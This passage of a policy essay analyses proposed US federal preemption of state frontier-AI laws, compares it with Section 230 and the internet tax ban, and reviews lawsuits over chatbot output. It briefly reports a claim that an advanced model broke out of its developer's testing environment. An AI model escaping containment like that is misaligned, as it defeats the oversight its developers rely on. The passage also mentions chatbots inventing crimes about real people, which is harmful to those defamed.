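Both bills target three state laws on the most advanced AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the June draft would "federalize" them by putting similar duties into federal law.

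The draft would also have displaced two California laws without creating an equivalent federal duty. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and the draft would have replaced part of that requirement with voluntary standards. H.R. 9925 apparently leaves both laws in place because neither is mainly about catastrophic risk.

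A law on hiring software illustrates the difference. Suppose a state requires the developer of a model that screens job applicants to test it for racial bias before release. Under the June draft, a court might decide that the state was regulating the model's development and block the rule for three years. Under H.R. 9925, the state could probably keep the rule, because biased hiring doesn't meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

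The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the state duties with three tiers of requirements for developers. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the lower tiers.

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks by the time they release it, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, such as theft of the model.
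- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do.
- **Very large frontier developers** must also retain a government-licensed organization to judge whether the plan is good enough. If that organization finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

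The Secretary could order a developer to stop building, releasing or using such a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding of danger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for breaking the reporting and audit rules. State attorneys general could help enforce the reporting and audit rules but could not issue emergency orders.

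### What would preemption save?

Supporters of the 2026 bills argue that a single rulebook will cost less and favor small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, contrasting the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork." Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, says it will let smaller companies build products instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape."

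The best-known dollar figure is for the broader ban. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, as S&P Global (2025) reported in December.

The estimated saving of $600 billion over the decade averages $60 billion a year and goes to the Treasury, not to companies. Federal taxes take in roughly 17 cents of every dollar of national output, so if the saving came entirely from higher tax revenue, output over the decade would have to be about $3.5 trillion higher than it would be with state AI laws. That is about $350 billion a year, which is about 1 percent of the American economy and one and a half times ITIF's yearly estimate for fifty state privacy laws.

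Cheaper government purchases could account for some of the $600 billion, in which case the economy would not have to grow as much. But any such estimate depends on assumptions about what laws fifty states would pass by 2035 and how much each would slow the use of AI. Few of those laws existed when CCIA made its forecast. The figure also isn't evidence for H.R. 9925, because that bill would leave most state AI laws in place.

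At a debate in Washington on December 1, 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a narrower case, warning that differing state rules could fall hardest on small businesses and lead some services to leave a state, Keith reports. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. His priority was a consistent national approach.

The state laws that H.R. 9925 targets put most of their duties on developers with large revenues, so preempting them would do little for small companies. A developer in the bill's "large" tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. If complying with state frontier laws cost it $3 million a year, that would add less than 1 percent to its AI spending. Small companies have a stronger complaint about AB 2013, which applies to start-ups and open-source projects as well as to Google. The June draft would have freed them from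 that law, but H.R. 9925 apparently would not.

Schruers also gave an example of conflicting rules. Some laws require online services to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information that could verify them. These laws could conflict, though a company might satisfy both by checking a document and then deleting it. Neither bill would resolve such a conflict, because H.R. 9925 expressly lets states keep their age-verification laws and the June draft preserved rules on how companies offer AI to the public.

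The three frontier laws differ less. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. A company can meet all three deadlines by reporting incidents that pose such a risk within 24 hours and all others within 72. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and a developer can use the same audit everywhere. New York and Illinois also require companies to file ownership information with state agencies, which creates some duplicate paperwork.

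Definitions are a more serious problem. If two states define an incident differently, lawyers have to check each event against both definitions. Schruers fears that states will also define AI products differently, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists reducing fragmentation among supporters' main reasons for a federal baseline. So far, though, a company can mostly comply with the three frontier laws by following the strictest rule on each point. The prediction that state laws will make contradictory demands on frontier developers has not come true yet, but three laws are a small sample and more states may pass their own.

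### What would states lose?

Opponents of preemption predict that it will leave people without a remedy when AI harms them, which was a strong objection to the 2025 ban. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the ban would have preserved criminal penalties for spreading sexually explicit AI fakes of real people but blocked state laws that let victims sue. A woman whose former partner posted such a fake could then have had to rely on a prosecutor to take the case. According to the same document, one of the laws it lists, Washington State's, might have survived.

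The objection is weaker for the June draft, which expressly preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), still objected to the line between development and deployment. ARI argued that the core safety work happens while a developer is building a model. A hospital or employer that buys the model may have no way to fix it. If states could regulate only the buyer, they might regulate the party least able to prevent harm.

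Lawyers disagree about how much state law the draft would have displaced. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called its preemption "sweeping," and Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that it was "extremely narrow." In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a court might treat the law as a rule about development if complying meant retraining the model.

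H.R. 9925 addresses much of ARI's objection by listing the subjects it covers and protecting laws about minors, but the word "new" creates a different uncertainty. Neither the bill's definitions nor its preemption section specifies whether an obligation is "new" if it goes beyond the federal rules or only if a state adopts it later. Under the second reading, the existing California law could survive, although Trahan's office says the clause targets that law.

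A second complaint is that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. This was true of the 2025 ban, but the 2026 bills would impose substantial federal duties. Keith reports that at the December debate, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, made the more modest demand that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts with state law.

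By that standard, the bills fall short in some respects. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The federal maximum would be $1 million per violation per day, so it could be lower or higher depending on how long a violation lasts. California and Illinois also require frontier developers to give employees an internal way to report dangers anonymously, which the June draft did not. H.R. 9925 has no whistleblower section, but it doesn't preempt state laws on that subject, so their protections would apparently remain. But both federal bills would license the outside organizations that judge developers' safety plans, which none of the three state laws does.

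H.R. 9925 also leaves three gaps that are easy to miss:

1. Its preemption section sets no later starting date, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their safety plans. A state might have to stop enforcing its rule before the federal one applied, as happened with Vermont's food labels.
2. The bill bars states from requiring incident reports about any "AI model," but federal reporting covers only frontier models. A state apparently could not require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model, and no federal rule in the bill would either.
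3. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape the federal duties until Congress changed the law.

Congress could fix all three gaps and still keep a national standard. The third matters most for a permanent law, because a threshold that suits 2026 could be badly out of date by 2030.

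The opponents' last prediction is about the time limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December audience, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," and worried that states would be unable to respond to new dangers. In June, 203 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, had asked Congress to remove preemption from the draft for much the same reason.

Trahan's change of mind supports Fiefia's point about speed, since a single new model helped persuade her to back a bill. But Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. H.R. 9925 divides authority in nearly the same way. His remaining disagreement with it may be mostly about his own Utah bill, much of which it would preempt. As Keith describes it, the Utah bill would make AI companies disclose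 their safety plans and any incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

Trahan's office defends the three-year limit as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged." It might do that, though Congress kept renewing its three-year ban on internet access taxes until it made the ban permanent. H.R. 9925 doesn't require Congress to vote again. The prediction that three years is too long can be tested only if some form of preemption passes. A fair test would look for a harm that appeared during the ban and that states tried to address but federal law didn't cover.

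### What state AI laws have shown so far

Most of the state laws are too new to settle these disputes. California's SB 53 and a broader Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Colorado's law is on hold, so there is no evidence yet of what complying with either one costs.

Even the California law's cost is hard to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the state required them, so not all of their current spending on those frameworks is due to the law. A useful estimate would count only the additional staff, legal work and delay since January. In Texas, companies would also have to separate the cost of the AI law from that of older privacy and discrimination rules.

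Schruers's prediction that services will leave strict states is easier to check. Someone could count the AI products that companies sell elsewhere but withhold from California or Texas, and compare the companies' stated reasons with what they do in states without similar laws. Keith's account of the debate includes no example of a service that has left. Comparing states would also miss any product that a company delayed nationwide.

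Investment figures are harder to use. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology stocks in the days after the November elections and links it to the new Congress. Investors may have feared federal AI rules, but they may also have feared limits on data centers or lower profits. The size and timing of the fall don't show what any state law has cost. AI companies also sell nationwide, so a California rule can lower the value of a company based in Texas.

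The incident reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services should eventually provide evidence about harm. The office's first public summary is due in 2027. An increase in reports would not necessarily mean that AI had become more dangerous, because a reporting law also reveals problems that already existed. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of H.R. 9925, said that an advanced model had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and she used the case to argue for mandatory reporting, though one public incident doesn't show how many others never became public.

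At the debate, Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy." States can test some AI laws better than others. If Colorado regulates hiring software and Utah doesn't, researchers can compare job applicants in the two states. But if California makes a developer improve the security of a frontier model, people in Utah get the same model, so there is no unaffected state for comparison, whether or not Congress acts. The effects of the state laws on cost, investment and safety are all *undecidable* for now.

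### Would state laws help China win?

Supporters of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The ban did not pass, and 17 months after the Senate vote American companies still have the strongest models. That counts against any prediction of a quick defeat, but the United States could still lose later. Supporters didn't say when it would lose or how to measure losing.

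Abiri argues that this case for deregulation depends on three assumptions. The first is that moving faster creates a durable lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, and argues that an advantage that lasts only months isn't worth giving up permanent safety rules for. But in late 2026 the best openly released Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, and a country can stay a few months ahead for years if it keeps improving.

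The second assumption is that removing rules makes innovation much faster. Abiri responds that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with having "created Tesla and BYD," two electric carmakers. Government subsidies also helped both companies, so the example is weaker than he suggests. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. The French study of companies near 50 employees found that labor rules slowed innovation, at least for small inventions. Whether a rule slows innovation evidently depends on what it requires.

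The third assumption is that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, but Abiri expects it to make the country less safe. He warns of cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If a dangerous ability spreads to rivals within months, the country that developed it first may soon face it as a threat.

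The best reply to Abiri is that even if leads are short, as he claims, they are worth protecting. If the United States is only six months ahead, a three-month delay would halve its lead. Those months could matter a great deal, because a country that is first to build a model that finds flaws in software can repair its own systems before a rival has a similar model.

That is a serious argument against making developers wait for approval before release. It is much weaker against SB 53 or H.R. 9925, which let a developer publish the required report on the day it releases a model. It is also of little help in deciding whether states or Congress should write the rules, since a three-month federal review would delay a release as long as a three-month state one. H.R. 9925 gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt a model.

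## How far the earlier cases resemble AI

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, compares the race with China to an earlier one with Europe. In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he argues that President Clinton and Congress regulated the early internet lightly, while Europe made companies get approval first and killed its technology industry. "I think we are at a similar fork in the road," he says. National Review reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune has also called for "a light touch," though he acknowledged that the internet has long had some rules.

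Other supporters of preemption cite the ban on internet access taxes. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, wrote that Congress should preempt state AI rules "like they did internet taxes." Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* makes the same comparison.

Opponents of preemption draw a different lesson from the 1990s. In *A New Section 230* (2025), ARI president Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, described preemption as "version 2.0 of Section 230" and predicted that it would repeat social media's failures on child safety, elections and accountability. Some conservatives agree. Concerned Women for America warns in *History Doesn't Repeat, But It Often Rhymes* that Congress is "poised to make the same mistake again."

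Carson developed the argument on March 18, 2026, at a Senate hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he calls Section 230 a "meta-law," meaning a law that determines who governs an industry rather than how it is governed. He thinks such laws are hard to correct because courts stop developing their own rules and the industry grows strong enough to resist new rules.

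Cruz, who chaired the hearing, opposed repealing Section 230 but complained that big technology companies had become "the new speech police" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). He too dislikes some results of the light regulation he recommends. Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who used to work for Google, defended the law as better than the alternatives so far. But in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), she calls every rule of this kind "a prediction — and a gamble" about how companies and users will behave.

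### Checking the analogies

Cruz's evidence is that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributes part of the gap to shale oil and gas. The American population has also grown by about 30 percent since 1993, compared with less than 10 percent in the countries now in the EU. His description of European law is inaccurate for most of the period. Since 2000, the EU's E-Commerce Directive has barred member governments from requiring prior approval just to offer an online service and has given hosts a conditional safe harbor.

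The table compares the earlier policies with two of the AI proposals.

| Policy | Did it remove liability or only choose who regulates? | Did a federal rule replace state rules? | Was the industry young and small? | Could mistakes be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Removed liability and stopped states from restoring it | Yes, usually with a rule of no liability | Yes | Slowly, and mostly by courts |
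| Clinton's internet framework (1997) | Neither | It displaced no state rules | Yes | Easily, by a later president |
| Internet access tax ban (1998) | Neither; it stopped state taxes | No | Young, but it included large phone companies | Yes at each expiry, until Congress made it permanent |
| Social media (no general statute) | Section 230 blocked most lawsuits | No, but states could still write many rules | Only at first | Partly, and late |
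| Proposed AI ban (2025) | Mostly chose who regulates, but blocked some rights to sue | No | New products, some from very large companies | Yes, after ten years or by a new act of Congress |
| H.R. 9925 (2026) | Chooses who regulates | Yes | New products from very large companies | Only by a new act of Congress |

Clinton's framework is the weakest precedent for preemption because it was a statement of federal policy that left state law alone. Lawfare lists it with Section 230 and the tax ban as part of Clinton's approach to the internet and quotes its principle that "the private sector should lead," but the framework supports federal restraint rather than blocking state laws.

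The tax ban is the closest match for the 2025 AI proposal, since both would stop state action without putting a federal rule in its place. However, the 1998 act let states keep their existing taxes for years, while the AI ban would have suspended laws already in force. Wrongly blocking a safety rule is also harder to remedy than wrongly blocking a tax, because a state can raise lost revenue another way but can't undo an injury. Because GAO found no sign that access taxes had slowed the spread of broadband, the tax ban is weak evidence that preemption helps a technology grow.

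Carson's term "meta-law" fits preemption better than it fits Section 230. In Section 230, Congress itself set the rule on liability for users' posts, which was usually no liability, rather than only deciding who would set it. Carson also told senators that preemption without a federal framework would stop states from applying their tort law, the law of injuries, to AI. That overstates the effect of the 2025 ban, which had an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, and it isn't true of the 2026 bills, which came out after he testified. He said preemption should come only with a genuine federal framework, which could include independent audits, and H.R. 9925 would require such audits.

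The history of social media supports only part of the case against preemption. Section 230 blocked lawsuits, but states could have passed age limits and privacy laws years earlier than they did. States that are free to act may not act in time, but a permanent federal ban on state laws would prevent them from acting even late.

The argument for protecting an infant industry was stronger for the internet in 1996 than it is for AI today. Carson's *Learning From Section 230* cites World Bank data showing that only 16 percent of Americans used the internet then. Google and Meta were already among the world's largest companies before they released chatbots. A start-up that builds on someone else's model is more like the online services of 1996.

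Carson calls the consequences of Section 230 "nearly uncorrectable," which now looks too strong. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) describes how juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles got around the law within a day of each other in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the ruling removes the law's main benefit, the early dismissal of bad cases.

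Still, the correction took decades, and most of it came from courts. At the March hearing, Cruz agreed with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that Section 230 is "not one of the 10 Commandments," but senators showed little agreement on how to change it.

### Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

Section 230 protects a service from claims over information that someone else provided, such as the advertisements on AOL that harmed Kenneth Zeran. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, no one else wrote the accusation. Cox and Wyden have said that their law doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch appears to agree, according to the Cato Institute. At the hearing, Carson and Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute took the same view, and Keller seemed to accept it.

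The argument for applying Section 230 to AI is that a chatbot summarizes training data written by other people, much as a search engine shows snippets of web pages. A federal appeals court has held that Section 230 protects Google's snippets. Cato finds the comparison logical but expects many judges to reject it. Law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), points out that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

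The user's part in producing the output complicates the question. Jess Miers, another law professor, told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using its chatbot, Grok, to make child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI over what Grok produces. On hosting, Carson told senators that Facebook keeps its protection when a user posts an AI image there. A company that both generates an image and hosts it, as Musk's does with Grok and X, could plausibly be liable for generating it but immune for hosting it.

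Two rulings in 2026 let lawsuits over AI output go forward. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to create their advertisements. A federal court in California declined to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge gave the example of a scammer who requests an ad promising enormous weekly returns, and a tool that adds its own line about living paycheck to paycheck. Meta would be responsible for creating that line. Who created the ad affects liability, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, because a company that merely helps with a false advertisement is usually liable only if it knew about the falsehood, but the ad's creator can be liable without knowing.

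The other ruling came in July from Judge Meghan Adams of Delaware, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's chatbots generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. Google gave three reasons to dismiss the suit, and Section 230 was not among them. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot's own output put the number of users who received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that this output is unreliable, since his complaint is that the chatbot makes things up. Both rulings came at the first stage of a case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

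AI companies have other defenses. OpenAI, which faces three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

### Where AI differs

AI is changing faster than the earlier technologies did, which is a reason to avoid rules that are hard to amend. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, asked the witnesses whether anything Congress passed would be obsolete in ten years, and Keller and Farid Johnson both said the risk was high. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, doubted that government could keep up at all and preferred to let lawsuits, which rest mostly on state law, set the standards.

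States can also legislate quickly. In May 2026, Minnesota enacted the first state ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on August 1, and xAI sued to stop it (Fortune, 2026). But state laws can become outdated too, and Colorado began rewriting its AI law before it took effect. On balance, speed favors state action, or a federal law that expires or that an agency can update.

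The most advanced models come from a few very large companies. That helps the case for a single federal rule, because one office could supervise them and each model serves the whole country. It also weakens the complaint about cost, since these companies can afford to follow several state laws. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before a judge refused on September 4 to suspend the law. Changing a feature in one state is therefore evidently possible, although Americans for Tax Reform calls it "impossible" for companies using AI to comply with fifty states' laws. Training a model differently for each state would be far harder, so the argument for a federal rule is stronger for laws that affect training.

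Lawsuits threaten small companies more than large ones. Keller compares YouTube with Veoh, a smaller video site that faced very similar copyright claims. Both won, but YouTube spent more than $100 million on legal fees and Veoh went bankrupt. That is an argument for protecting small AI companies from expensive litigation, which the 2026 preemption bills would not do.

AI's use in every sector mostly supports the states' case. Section 230 dealt with online services, and the tax ban dealt mainly with a charge on a monthly bill. Hospitals, insurers, employers, schools and police departments all use AI, and states already regulate or run many of them. A broad ban on state AI laws could stop a state from regulating an insurer's decision just because software made it. The American system for GM crops, which divided oversight among existing agencies, is a closer precedent than Section 230. But a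 small business using AI in several states could face many different rules. A federal standard for such uses would help that business, but the 2026 bills leave most of these uses to the states.

The possibility of catastrophic harm favors a federal rule. A biological attack or a cyberattack would cross state lines, and much of the relevant intelligence is secret. Lederberg proposed a similar division in 1977, leaving the risk of epidemics to federal law and local burdens to communities. But if a mistake could be irreversible, Congress also has more reason to keep state rules in force until the federal ones take effect. That gene splicing caused no epidemic is weak evidence about AI, because the safety of gene splicing depended on how poorly laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

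The last difference is that an AI company's own system writes the output. AI developers therefore probably lack the Section 230 immunity that social media companies had, and injured people can often sue under existing state law. This makes narrow preemption less dangerous than Carson's comparison suggests, as long as Congress leaves liability law unchanged. The risk of lawsuits also gives the industry a reason to ask for new protection. Cato argues that generative AI "may require additional legal protections to fully develop." A law granting them would resemble Section 230 much more closely than H.R. 9925 does.

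### Can four cases support a forecast?

A skeptic could object that four hand-picked cases can't predict what will happen with AI. The cases aren't independent, since Section 230 shaped both the early internet and social media. Cruz and Carson draw opposite lessons from the same law, which suggests that history can be made to fit almost any conclusion. Choosing famous technologies also leaves out any industries that regulation destroyed early. If strict rules destroyed half of all new industries, four chosen at random would all survive only one time in sixteen, while four chosen for their fame would always be survivors.

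This objection is correct about forecasts. The historical record can't be used to estimate the odds that a state law will slow AI or that preemption will lead to a disaster.

The cases can still test arguments that rely on them. Cambridge is enough to refute the claim that strict local rules always drive an industry away. Cruz's account of the 1990s has to fit what European law required, and Carson's account of Section 230 has to fit the verdicts of 2026. Anyone who dismisses the social media comparison because AI is different can't consistently rely on the early internet without showing that it is more like AI.

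Even if Cruz is wrong about why Europe fell behind, a single federal rule for the most powerful models could still be wise, because judging them requires classified intelligence.
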